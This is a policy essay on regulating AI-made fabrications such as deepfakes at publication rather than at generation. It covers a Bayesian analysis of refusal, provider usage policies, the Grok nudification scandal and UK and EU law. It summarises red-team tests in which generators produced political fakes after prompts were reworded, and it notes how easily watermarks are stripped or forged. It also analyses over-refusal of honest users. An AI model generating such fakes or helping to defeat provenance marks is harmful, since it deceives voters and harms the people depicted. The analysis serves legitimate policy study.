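# Regulating AI Fabrications When They Are Published Rather Than When They Are Generated

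## From AI model to audience: who could be made responsible for a fabrication

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video on request. Some of what people request is fabrication, meaning realistic content that shows something that did not happen or that its apparent source did not make. The best-known kind is the deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. A comedian might want a fake speech for a sketch. A fraudster might want a fake invoice, and a company might want the same invoice to learn which of its staff would pay it. A company might also want decoy documents to waste an intruder's time. Both of the company's uses are examples of defensive deception, which is fabrication used to protect.

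A law against harmful uses of AI fabrications can apply when the content is generated, when it is published, or when it is amplified through recommendation, advertising or coordinated accounts. One school of thought would leave generation largely free and regulate publication and amplification. American states have mostly taken this approach. *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball, 2024), a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, reported more than 300 deepfake bills in that year's state sessions and found that nearly all state laws at the time made users liable for spreading certain kinds of content. Most state laws on political deepfakes are less strict, requiring political actors only to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

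### One video, from prompt to viewer

A user might ask a video generator for a realistic clip of a town's mayor admitting to a bribe the mayor never took. The user could be a satirist, a trainer helping the mayor's press office rehearse its response to such a clip, or someone working for a rival candidate. All three could type the same prompt, and only the user knows the real purpose. A law could make it an offence to create the clip, or it could apply only once the clip is shared.

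The company that answers the request is the provider, the EU AI Act's term for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The provider has the prompt and perhaps the account's earlier prompts. It can often tell that the clip shows a real official, but it does not know where the file will go next. A law could require it to refuse the request, mark the result as AI-made, keep records that lead back to the user, or pay damages if the clip hurts someone.

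How much of this a provider can do depends on how it distributes its model. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a policy paper from the campaign group Control AI, contrasts the image generator DALL-E with the deepfake tool DeepFaceLab. OpenAI kept DALL-E behind its own interface, so users needed an account, and the company could filter and log requests, cut off an abuser or patch the model. The makers of DeepFaceLab let people download it, and after that they could neither monitor its use nor take it back. Anyone can download the parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. If the mayor clip comes from such a model on the user's own machine, no company sees the prompt. If the user rents processors from another company, a law could require that company to check who its customers are, though it will rarely know what they are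 making.

The provider may have put a machine-readable mark in the file it returns to the user, so that software can identify the file as AI-made. Content Credentials, often called C2PA after the coalition behind them, are an industry standard for cryptographically signed metadata that records how a file was made and edited. A watermark is embedded in the pixels, sound or words. Neither kind of mark shows why the user made the file, and nobody else can protect the mark while the file is on the user's computer. A screenshot copies the picture but not the metadata. Ball adds that a user with some technical skill can attach counterfeit credentials to a fake, so that a platform displaying them would be vouching for it. A law could forbid people to strip or forge marks, though it might do little to stop someone already intent on deceit.

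Someone then posts the clip, perhaps the user or a friend the user sent it to. Whoever posts it chooses the caption and the audience, and usually knows whether the confession is real, although a person who passes it on may believe it. The EU's term "deployer" covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal non-professional use. It includes a campaign office that generates and posts the clip, but not a neighbour who only reposts it and has used no AI system. A law could require the person posting to disclose that the clip is AI-made, take it down, or compensate the mayor, and it could add criminal penalties.

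The clip is now on a platform, a service that hosts, transmits or recommends content posted by others. The platform has the file, any surviving mark, the caption, the account's history and the complaints. It has no access to the prompt and does not know whether the mayor took a bribe. A law could require it to attach a visible label, a notice people can see or hear stating that the content is AI-made. (Chinese law calls this an "explicit label" and calls machine-readable marks "implicit labels".) A law could also require the platform to remove the clip, or to answer the mayor's complaint by a deadline.

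Recommending a fabrication should be treated separately from hosting it, because a clip with forty views on an obscure page becomes a different problem once the platform shows it to half the town. Platforms could therefore have a separate duty to limit reach, and another to check advertisements. Miotti and Wasil describe more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, which someone paid over $15,000 to promote on Facebook and which may have reached 400,000 people. It is harder to establish how far ordinary recommendation favours fabrications. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, write that social media algorithms have promoted deepfakes disproportionately for almost a decade, but they cite a company's blog post for this.

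The viewer is last in the chain and knows the least, seeing only the clip, the name of whoever shared it, and a label if there is one. Nobody proposes legal duties for viewers. The mayor knows for certain that the confession is false, but is outside the chain and can intervene only by complaining or suing.

### The argument for rules at publication

The case for regulating the later steps and leaving the earlier ones mostly alone rests on five premises.

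1. The AI model cannot verify the purpose for which a user wants a fabrication.
2. The harm comes with publication.
3. Publishers and platforms are in a better position than the model to judge the content or to disclose what it is.
4. Lawmakers can lawfully impose duties on publishers and platforms, and authorities can enforce them.
5. Those duties work when publishers and platforms meet them.

The reasoning behind the first premise appears in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a model lacks the context to tell use from misuse, so one trained to block misuse will refuse some legitimate users, such as the satirist, and help some malicious ones, such as the rival's helper with a good cover story. They would put the defences where attackers use the output. Email scanners and lists of blocked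 web addresses, for example, stop a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts a number of its points but rejects the generalisation. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and that choosing among them requires care in each case.

That reply is somewhat persuasive in the case of the mayor clip. A provider can refuse every realistic video of a serving politician without knowing what the video is for, though such a rule would also block satire. It can also mark everything it generates without knowing the purpose. So the first premise, even if wholly true, is an argument against requiring providers to sort good requests from bad ones, but not against requiring them to mark what they generate.

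The second premise rests on the idea that political disinformation needs a channel. In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau point out that making a synthetic image or recording does not guarantee any impact, and that propagandists depend on distribution, through the news in Stalin's Soviet Union and through social media now. The mayor clip deceives nobody while it stays on the user's hard drive. The premise looks weaker when someone uses a cloned voice to telephone one accountant. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, some people also consider certain outputs harmful in themselves and conclude that, for those outputs, the most efficient place to act is the development of the model.

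The third premise is easier to defend because it is a comparison. A platform may judge satire poorly and still judge it better than a model that has only the prompt to go on. The person posting usually knows exactly what the clip is, but a dishonest poster has every reason to keep quiet, and Stewart and Littau expect no malicious actor to use disclaimers properly. A duty to disclose would therefore mostly inform viewers about honest posts and leave the platform to find the dishonest ones.

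Premise four or five can hold without the other, since a duty can be lawful but useless, or effective but unconstitutional. Whether the fourth holds also depends on the country. In the United States, the First Amendment protects a good deal of false political speech, and Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An American court could reject the argument on this premise without affecting its merits in the European Union or China.

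Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* reaches the same conclusion without considering the user's purpose. It rates the guardrails on hosted models as modestly effective, but notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models that are already powerful enough for many applications. It infers that policy has to deal with the downstream effects of misuse. On this view, even a hosted model that could identify every user's purpose would make little difference, because the people who worry legislators most would be using a different model.

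### Four places to put the duties

In 2024 Ball advised US states to wait for harm and then pursue the person who caused it. States would penalise people who distribute a digital replica of someone else with proven malicious or deceptive intent. Making a deepfake would stay legal, and companies would not be liable for releasing a tool that can make one. Platforms would keep their safe harbour if they complied with removal requests within a set time, for which Ball suggests ten business days. The mayor could therefore pursue the rival's helper, if someone can identify the helper and prove the motive. The satirist could rely on an express exception for satire. One drawback is that a clip posted in the last week of a campaign could stay up past election day without the platform losing its protection.

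This reflects a distrust of duties that nobody can fulfil. Text watermarks disappear when users edit the wording, screenshots remove metadata, and a statute that requires reliable marking anyway gives the public a false sense of safety. A court case at least starts from a demonstrated harm. Ball considers existing law insufficient because some states protect only public figures, many allow lawsuits only over commercial misuse of a likeness, and some do not cover the voice. The study still proposes that courts and state agencies check for marks in documents submitted under penalty of perjury and treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

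Even people who want the law to act at publication may disagree about requiring proof of malice. *Destined to Deceive*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, proposes liability for foreseeable harm, considered in light of all the circumstances. Someone who posts the mayor clip as a joke, without comment, two days before the vote might be liable under that standard but not under Ball's test.

Stewart and Littau, who teach journalism, examine common provisions in the laws that 20 US states had passed against false images, video and audio of candidates, and find that most face serious First Amendment obstacles. They suggest that the better path may be "rooted in technology and the free market". AI companies would build a watermark into each file at creation, and platforms would scan uploads for it and label the content. The advantage is that no official has to rule on what is true. The label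 on the mayor clip would state its origin, and would be the same for the satirist and the rival. They think that giving the state power to decide what is false and whom to punish may be more dangerous than the deception.

They also rely on rebuttal, because opponents and journalists quickly exposed the most prominent political fakes. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a list of famous fakes leaves out any that nobody caught. They acknowledge weaknesses in their own remedy. AI companies lack a common watermarking standard, a screenshot may defeat the scan, and viewers who learn to trust labels may become less suspicious of unlabelled fakes. They also regard a platform's ranking of posts as protected editorial judgement, so a legal duty to limit the clip's reach would run into the same First Amendment trouble as a ban.

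Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues settle on AI developers by ruling out the other candidates. Users are numerous, anonymous and often unable to pay a judgment, and Section 230 protects the platforms. Developers profit from the technology and can make it safer for everyone by changing one design. The authors rely on product liability, the American case law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods. Courts commonly treat a design as defective if it lacks safety measures that would have been worth their cost, and most recognise a duty of care towards foreseeable victims as well as buyers. The article compares a developer that omits safeguards to a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable even though a child pulls the trigger.

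The authors developed this theory for sexual deepfakes. They consider a product safe if it lets investigators trace such an image to its creator and does not depict identifiable people, for instance by accepting text prompts but not uploaded photographs. A company that took these precautions would not be liable even if a victim were still harmed. The authors expect the theory to achieve less against political deepfakes, where courts will probably find no duty of care because no specific individual suffers "harm to democracy". It would then help the mayor only indirectly, through tracing features that companies had installed for another reason. Their reasoning fits a deceived electorate better than a named person whose fabricated confession is circulating, and they acknowledge that political deepfakes may harm the people they depict.

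Miotti and Wasil want duties along nearly the whole chain because a handful of companies can build powerful generators, billions of people can use them, and nobody can recall software that users have already downloaded. If the law punishes only users, they argue, deepfakes will keep spreading. They would make it a crime to create or disseminate deepfakes. Developers would be liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes, and so would companies that offer models or computing power if they failed to monitor for abuse. Precedents include the requirements that banks verify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and that manufacturers design satellite-navigation chips to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can put them in weapons.

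They propose nothing new for platforms. They credit Britain's Online Safety Act with covering social media companies, but complain that it leaves out the makers of AI models, so people share a fake widely before anyone removes it. Under their scheme, the rival's helper would commit an offence by generating the mayor clip. The satirist would depend on an exception for harmless manipulation, which they say a deepfake law could model on copyright and defamation law. Their list of reasonable steps includes offering models only through an interface, so that the company can withdraw access. Taken literally, that would rule out almost all open-weight video generators.

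Writers disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. A label on the mayor clip corrects a false belief, but a label on a sexual deepfake does little for the victim, who is humiliated whether or not viewers believe the picture, as both Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues and Miotti and Wasil stress. Someone who thinks first of sexual images will therefore want to prevent their creation, while someone who thinks first of elections will worry about what else such a rule would prevent.

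They also disagree about whether pursuing individuals is practical. Ball's plan works only if somebody can find the culprits, while Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call the pursuit of individual defendants futile. Yet they concede that people who spread a fake may be easier to identify than people who make one, because sharing it involves other people. This helps the case for regulating fabrications at publication.

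All four texts accept that a determined user can remove marks. Miotti and Wasil cite Harvard research on the impossibility of robust watermarking and conclude that marks can only supplement other rules. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think removable marks are still useful, because teenagers make many of the sexual fakes and a small obstacle will deter most people who act on a whim. A rival campaign in the last week before a vote is probably harder to deter.

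## What an AI model can know about why a fabrication is wanted

The satirist, the press-office trainer and the rival's helper could all ask for the mayor clip and say it is satire. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because a liar can make it as easily as an honest person. If making it gets people the clip, liars will make it too.

### Why the claim of satire changes nothing

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests for realistic clips of politicians, 200 of them from people who intend to deceive, and all 10,000 users say they are making satire. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under this rule, the odds of deception after the claim equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability that a deceiver makes the claim divided by the probability that an honest user does. The odds before the claim are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49.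 Everyone in both groups makes the claim, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 49, which means a given user still has a 2% chance of intending to deceive.

The claim would carry some information if deceivers made it less often. If only half of them made it, the odds of deception among users who did would fall to 1 to 98, and the 100 requests without it would all be deceptive. But once the provider started refusing requests that lacked the claim, the other 100 deceivers would add it.

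Whether the provider should refuse at 2% depends on the harm of refusing one honest user, *h*, and the harm of helping one deceiver, *d*. Refusing everybody does 9,800*h* of harm and helping everybody does 200*d*, so refusal is better only if *d* is more than 49 times *h*. More generally, refusal does less harm when the probability of deception, *p*, is greater than *h* / (*h* + *d*). A provider that considers helping a deceiver 100 times as bad as refusing an honest user has a threshold of just under 1% and should refuse all 10,000 requests. If it puts the ratio at 20, the threshold is nearly 5% and it should grant them all.

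The harm *d* and the loss *h* are both hard to estimate. The harm includes only what the provider's help adds, so it is smaller if the deceiver can easily download another model. The loss is smaller if the satirist can hire an impressionist.

### What a model can detect

A model cannot observe the purpose, but it can detect features of the request. Suppose 60% of the deceivers, and 1% of the honest users, tell the model to make the clip look like leaked phone footage with no sign of AI. That instruction is 60 times likelier to come from a deceiver, and it splits the 10,000 requests like this:

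| Requests | Honest | Deceptive | Share deceptive | Refuse if *d* / *h* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,800 | 200 | 2% | 49 |
| With the instruction | 98 | 120 | 55% | 0.8 |
| Without the instruction | 9,702 | 80 | 0.8% | 121 |

If the provider refused only the 218 requests with the instruction, it would stop most of the deceivers and turn away 98 honest users instead of 9,800. But deceivers who learn that the instruction triggers a refusal can adapt here too, by leaving it out and cropping or blurring the clip afterwards. A feature is therefore most useful to the provider if deceivers cannot do without it.

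People who want to deceive viewers usually need a realistic fabrication. A model can judge fairly well whether viewers might mistake its output for a recording, and a cartoon of the mayor will fool almost nobody. But some satire also works because it looks real for the first ten seconds, and a press office rehearsing its response to a fake wants a convincing clip too.

A name in the request shows that the clip could hurt a particular person. It does little to separate people who want to frame the mayor from satirists, because both need the mayor to be recognisable. A user can also sometimes avoid giving a name by uploading a photograph or describing the person.

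An instruction to hide that the content is artificial is the closest thing to evidence of intent, but it is also the easiest for a user to leave out. It can also have an innocent explanation. A film-maker may plan to disclose the use of AI in the credits, and a company testing its own staff needs a fake that isn't labelled as one.

A request for many personas, such as fifty invented residents who each complain about the mayor in a different voice, suggests an influence operation. Such an operation needs many personas, so its organisers cannot do without them, but they can split the work across several accounts. Novelists and game designers also want large casts, and nothing in the request shows whether the fifty characters will later be presented as real people.

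Models can often identify false stories. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the ratings company NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. This ability is of little use for guessing why someone wants a fabrication, because a satirical clip of a mayor's confession is as false as a fraudulent one.

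### What providers forbid

Providers' own rules mostly depend on facts outside the request. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to impersonate anyone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", and several of its other bans also include the phrase "in order to deceive". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Satirists would probably qualify for an exception, as would anyone who convincingly pretended to be a satirist.

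Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, prohibits impersonation that misleads people about where content comes from, but expressly allows "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". For elections, it forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic". Neowin reported that in 2025 Anthropic replaced its ban on all political content with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses. The exception for satire is generous, but people disclose that content is satire when they post it, after the model has generated it, so Anthropic has in effect put a rule about publication into the terms for a generation tool.

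OpenAI relies more on what it can observe. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The likeness rule depends on how the result looks, so a photorealistic clip of a mayor breaks it whoever asks for it. The policies don't mention satire, so a satirist would have to make the clip look fake or get one of the exceptions that OpenAI grants case by case to approved partners.

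OpenAI's ban on political campaigning also depends more on conduct than on motive. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may get help with a speech that a person will deliver, but not with individualised emails to voters, even if a human reviews each one. The policy also prohibits fake endorsements, fake voter letters and "deceptive synthetic media".

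SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers Grok, the chatbot of the company formerly called xAI. It prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person", fabricating evidence, and removing watermarks or provenance metadata. It also prohibits portraying a person in a false light, with no exception for satire. Read literally, that rule would cover both the satirist's clip of the mayor and the rival's.

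### How often generators comply

These policies bind users, and a company can close the account of someone who breaks them. The model and its filters determine whether a user gets the image in the first place.

In October 2026 NewsGuard sent 20 requests to ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI's newest image generator, for incriminating pictures of ten Democratic and ten Republican candidates in the US midterm elections. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026), the generator fulfilled 16 of them. One image showed Ashley Hinson, a Senate candidate in Iowa, at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence that they ever met. The test was small, and even if the requests were a random sample, the true rate at which the generator fulfills such requests could lie between about 58% and 92%.

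OpenAI reports very different figures in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from an automated test with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. In the political category, the Sunburst version of the generator produced an image rated safe for 90.4% of prompts, the filters blocked 9.2%, and a violating image got through for 0.35%. (Those percentages would fit a set of 282 prompts with a single violating image.) OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a separate category, "other", where violating images got through for 1.64% of prompts.

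Different prompts may explain part of the gap between 80% and less than 2%, and different definitions of a safe image may explain more. NewsGuard counted a picture as a failure if it supported the false story, whereas OpenAI used automated labels based on its policies. A picture of a candidate at a party contains no gore or nudity, and it looks harmless to a grader who does not know the scene is invented. The system card has no example images, so this explanation is a guess. OpenAI says its monitor for prompts and images is a model trained to reason about "prompt intent", but the only evidence of intent available to it is what the user supplies.

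The choice of subject also matters. Infobae notes that when researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice asked the standard version of ChatGPT for photographs of election fraud, it returned cartoon-like illustrations. The researchers tested six image generators in the spring and again in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company.

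Other tests point the same way as NewsGuard's:

- In October 2025 NewsGuard gave OpenAI's video generator Sora 20 false claims, rewording a prompt up to twice after a refusal. Infobae puts the success rate at 80%. Most of the results imitated news broadcasts, as NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* describes, and five of the claims had originated with Russian influence operations.
- Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro produced images for all 30 false claims in a test by Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*.
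- The German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for fake news posts from real broadcasters, using eight false claims. ChatGPT produced almost all of them, Gemini imitated the BBC and the New York Times, Copilot complied but added a visible label, and Meta AI refused, Notebookcheck reports.

All of these testers were trying to get falsehoods, so their results show what a determined user can obtain, not how often ordinary users try. The results are still evidence against the claim that hosted generators already screen out political fabrications.

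OpenAI has screened more strictly in the past. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, obtained election disinformation in 41% of its tests of four image tools, but ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate, according to Reuters' *Watchdog Group Says OpenAI and Microsoft AI Tools Can Create Election Misinformation*. The prompts differed from NewsGuard's, so the comparison with its result of 16 out of 20 is rough.

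A blanket refusal of that kind affects many people. In the month before the 2024 election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main tickets (cited in Greene et al., 2025). OpenAI could not have known how many of those users meant to deceive anyone. If 2% of the requests were deceptive, as in the invented example, it would have turned away about 245,000 honest requests to stop 5,000 deceptive ones.

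NewsGuard, CORRECTIV and the Center for Countering Digital Hate looked for cases where generators complied with requests they should have refused, so their results do not show how often generators refuse recognisable satire. One clue is that OpenAI lists "religious satire", which American law protects, among the content its filters should guard against. The filters blocked 23.9% of the prompts in a category that includes religious satire, jailbreak attempts and much else.

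Results for text look better, at least by Anthropic's own account. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of two Claude models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 in 99.8% of cases. In simulated conversations that built up an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. The harmful requests asked for things like misinformation, while the legitimate ones asked for things like campaign material. The test therefore shows that Claude can recognise a harmful request, which is easier than telling apart two people who send the same request for different reasons.

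Chatbot makers have also found that refusing to answer has drawbacks. In August 2024, the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's yearly test on false news claims declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later, after the companies had added web search, the chatbots never declined and repeated the falsehood in 35% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*.

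### Choices other than helping or refusing

The main reply to the first premise is that a provider has options between the two considered so far, and that some of them work equally well whatever the user wants. Considering only two options makes the provider's ignorance of the user's purpose look more damaging than it is.

One option is to alter the output. Since October 2026, OpenAI has answered requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, with cartoons. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says this reduces the risk of someone mistaking an imagined scene for evidence, while it "preserves room for illustrations and social commentary". A Tom's Guide reporter asked for a photorealistic picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and received an illustration (*ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election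 deepfakes*, 2026). When the reporter asked again for realism, ChatGPT produced a better illustration.

This approach avoids the Bayes problem because it removes the realism that deceivers need without requiring anyone to identify them. It doesn't affect satirists who draw cartoons, but those who parody news footage can't make the parody look real, and an election office can't get realistic fakes to train its staff. The rule also covers only certain subjects. A compromising photograph of a candidate need not depict election interference, which may be why NewsGuard obtained so many of them that month.

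A provider could instead keep the realism and add a visible label, as Copilot did for CORRECTIV. Many satirists would accept the label because they want the audience to get the joke, but a deceiver would not. The provider would therefore learn more from making users choose between a labelled clip and no clip than from any purpose they state. Suppose that 9,000 of the 9,800 honest users accept the label, but only 20 of the 200 deceivers do. The 980 people who refuse it include 180 deceivers, or 18%, compared with 2% of all users. The provider can then question only this smaller group.

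All this assumes that the label stays on. NewsGuard found that users could easily remove Sora's label, and if everyone knows that, deceivers will accept the label too and the odds return to 1 to 49. The label also causes problems for honest users, because it spoils a deadpan parody and gives away a training exercise. A machine-readable mark is less intrusive, and OpenAI now puts both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in its images, but it helps viewers only if a platform or another checker reads it.

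Verifying accounts would give the provider some evidence from outside the prompt. Anthropic already has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI gives verified defenders, including makers of voting machines, access to its strongest models for cyber defence. Neither company describes an equivalent for satirists or documentary-makers.

Verification would establish who users are but not why they want a fabrication, so the rival's helper might well pass. It would still make lying riskier, since the provider could close the account and identify the culprit to a court. Honest users would lose some privacy and face delays. Someone with good reason to mock a government anonymously would have to trust a company with a record linking their name to the joke. The provider would also have to decide who counts as a satirist, which is easy for a television programme but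 harder for a teenager with 300 followers.

A provider can also look for patterns across requests. A companion page to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for behaviour suggesting misuse. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. When NewsGuard asked OpenAI about the candidate images, a spokesperson replied that the company monitors and takes action against users who try to interfere in elections. The spokesperson was defending OpenAI's account enforcement more than its image filter.

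A user's request history can greatly change the odds that the user intends to deceive. Suppose the person who ordered the mayor clip then requests fifty comments from shocked residents, and that deceivers are 50 times likelier than satirists to do this. The odds of deception would rise from 1:49 to roughly even. Further requests like this would raise them more, but the provider could not multiply the ratios if people tended to make these requests together whatever their purpose.

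One drawback is that a company must keep and examine its customers' conversations, most of which are innocent. A comedy writer who spends three weeks inventing a fake campaign, with posters and angry supporters, will have much the same history as a propagandist and may lose the account. OpenAI allows appeals, but a topical joke may be stale by the time one succeeds. The provider also accumulates the evidence only after the first files have left its system, and a person who opens an account to make a single clip leaves no pattern.

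## Fabrications that do harm or good without being posted publicly

The premise that harm comes with publication fits the mayor clip better than it fits some other fabrications. Some may harm a person when only the maker has seen them, and others do harm once they reach a single recipient, such as a judge. A few protect an organisation, but only if the people who encounter them don't know they are fake.

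It helps to sort the harmful ones by when the harm occurs:

| When the harm occurs | Examples | What rules on posting, labelling and removal can do |
|---|---|---|
| At creation | Sexual images of real people, child abuse material | Limit the spread of copies that someone posts |
| On private delivery | Cloned-voice fraud, forged evidence sent to a court, insurer or employer | Almost nothing |
| On public release | Election deepfakes | Inform the audience or reduce its size |

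A single file can move between these classes. Someone might make a sexual image of a colleague, send it to her with a demand for money, and post it when she refuses to pay. The argument is simplest for public release, which is also what the EU's disclosure rules and American state laws on political deepfakes mainly address.

### Sexual images of real people

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to turn a photograph of a colleague into a nude image, looks at it and deletes it. On one view he has already wronged her, whether or not she finds out. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans such tools, treats non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence in itself and lists dignity and personal autonomy among the rights at risk. For child abuse material, it also cites the danger that synthetic images normalise abuse, a danger that doesn't depend on any particular child learning of them.

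A sceptic could answer that the colleague is no worse off than if the man had imagined the scene, but might still support a ban for a practical reason. If he had kept the file, she could not have stopped him from sharing it, and a later takedown would not make her co-workers forget it. On this view, the harm comes with sharing, but a rule about sharing cannot take effect in time to prevent it. Whether creation is itself a wrong matters most for the man. If it is, the law has grounds to prosecute him, whereas the practical argument mostly supports controls on the tool.

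On either view, it matters much less than it did with satire that the provider doesn't know the user's purpose. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a realistic nude of an identifiable person who hasn't agreed to it, so refusing an honest user does so little harm that even a small probability of misuse justifies a refusal. A prompt proves neither purpose nor consent, but the provider can refuse until it has evidence of consent.

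### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this took only a picture and a few words.

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Using AI-assisted classification, the group counted 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. That extrapolates to about 3 million sexualised images on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. About 23,000 of those appeared to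 show children.

Sampling error for the 65% estimate is small, at less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is based on only about 101 images in the sample, so chance alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualized image matters more, and the 3 million figure is not a count of non-consensual nudes. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and dates the sample from 29 December to 9 January. Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine prompts or original photographs, or determine consent.

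The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively and found that at least 1.8 million images, or 41% of the posts it reviewed, most likely sexualised women. The research group AI Forensics studied tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and that 81% of those people presented as women.

These counts exclude images that people made in the separate Grok app and kept private. On X, Grok published what it generated, so the scandal doesn't show whether creation alone does harm. It is better evidence for the practical argument, because at an estimated 190 sexualised images a minute, victims and moderators could not realistically keep up. In mid-January, 29% of the sexualised images of minors in the sample were still online.

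X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on 8–9 January. About a week later it announced that it would block all users from editing real people into revealing clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The safeguard therefore depended on local law. Even then, Reuters found Grok sexualising people after users had said that the subjects did not consent, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Because the users had stated this, a missing guardrail explains the result better than any difficulty in inferring their intent.

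### What the regulators could reach

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of the images spreading and had taken them down quickly. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. An image that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the web, usually falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic, and even then the duty is to check the user's age. British platform law therefore had the gap that critics of publication rules object to.

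Ofcom used persuasion to narrow the gap. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports that the standalone service had stopped letting people generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes, and that the company had blocked users with British internet addresses from generating pornographic images. As of that update, Ofcom had limited its case against X itself to the duties on illegal content and had not decided whether to issue a provisional notice. A final finding against X could bring a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

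The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle's account of 3 December describes a case still awaiting its outcome. X has published three annual risk reports under that law, and none assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". (The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains.)

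Data protection authorities can regulate generation more directly, because digitally undressing someone in a photograph involves processing personal data. Britain's Information Commissioner is examining how the company developed Grok and whether it had safeguards against harmful images. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also opened an inquiry.

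Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new prohibitions when it has not enforced its existing rules. That is a fair complaint about X, whose risk assessment should have covered Grok. It is less convincing for a website that alters a photograph to make someone appear naked and returns it to one user. Even if the Commission vigorously enforces a duty on large platforms, that duty will not reach such a website if it is not a large platform.

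### Laws against making the images

Since 6 February 2026, British law has made it an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created, including with AI. Sharing such an image, or threatening to, was already an offence. Possessing sexual images of children is illegal whether or not they are artificial. In January the government also confirmed plans to ban nudification tools, although Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, noted uncertainty over whether the ban would cover multi-purpose systems like Grok. Platforms still have duties about what spreads, and in September Ofcom warned them that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

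The EU has concentrated on the tools, banning providers from placing a system on the EU market if they intend it to make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December. Providers also break it if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which can include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering results. Deployers break it only if they deliberately use a system to make this material.

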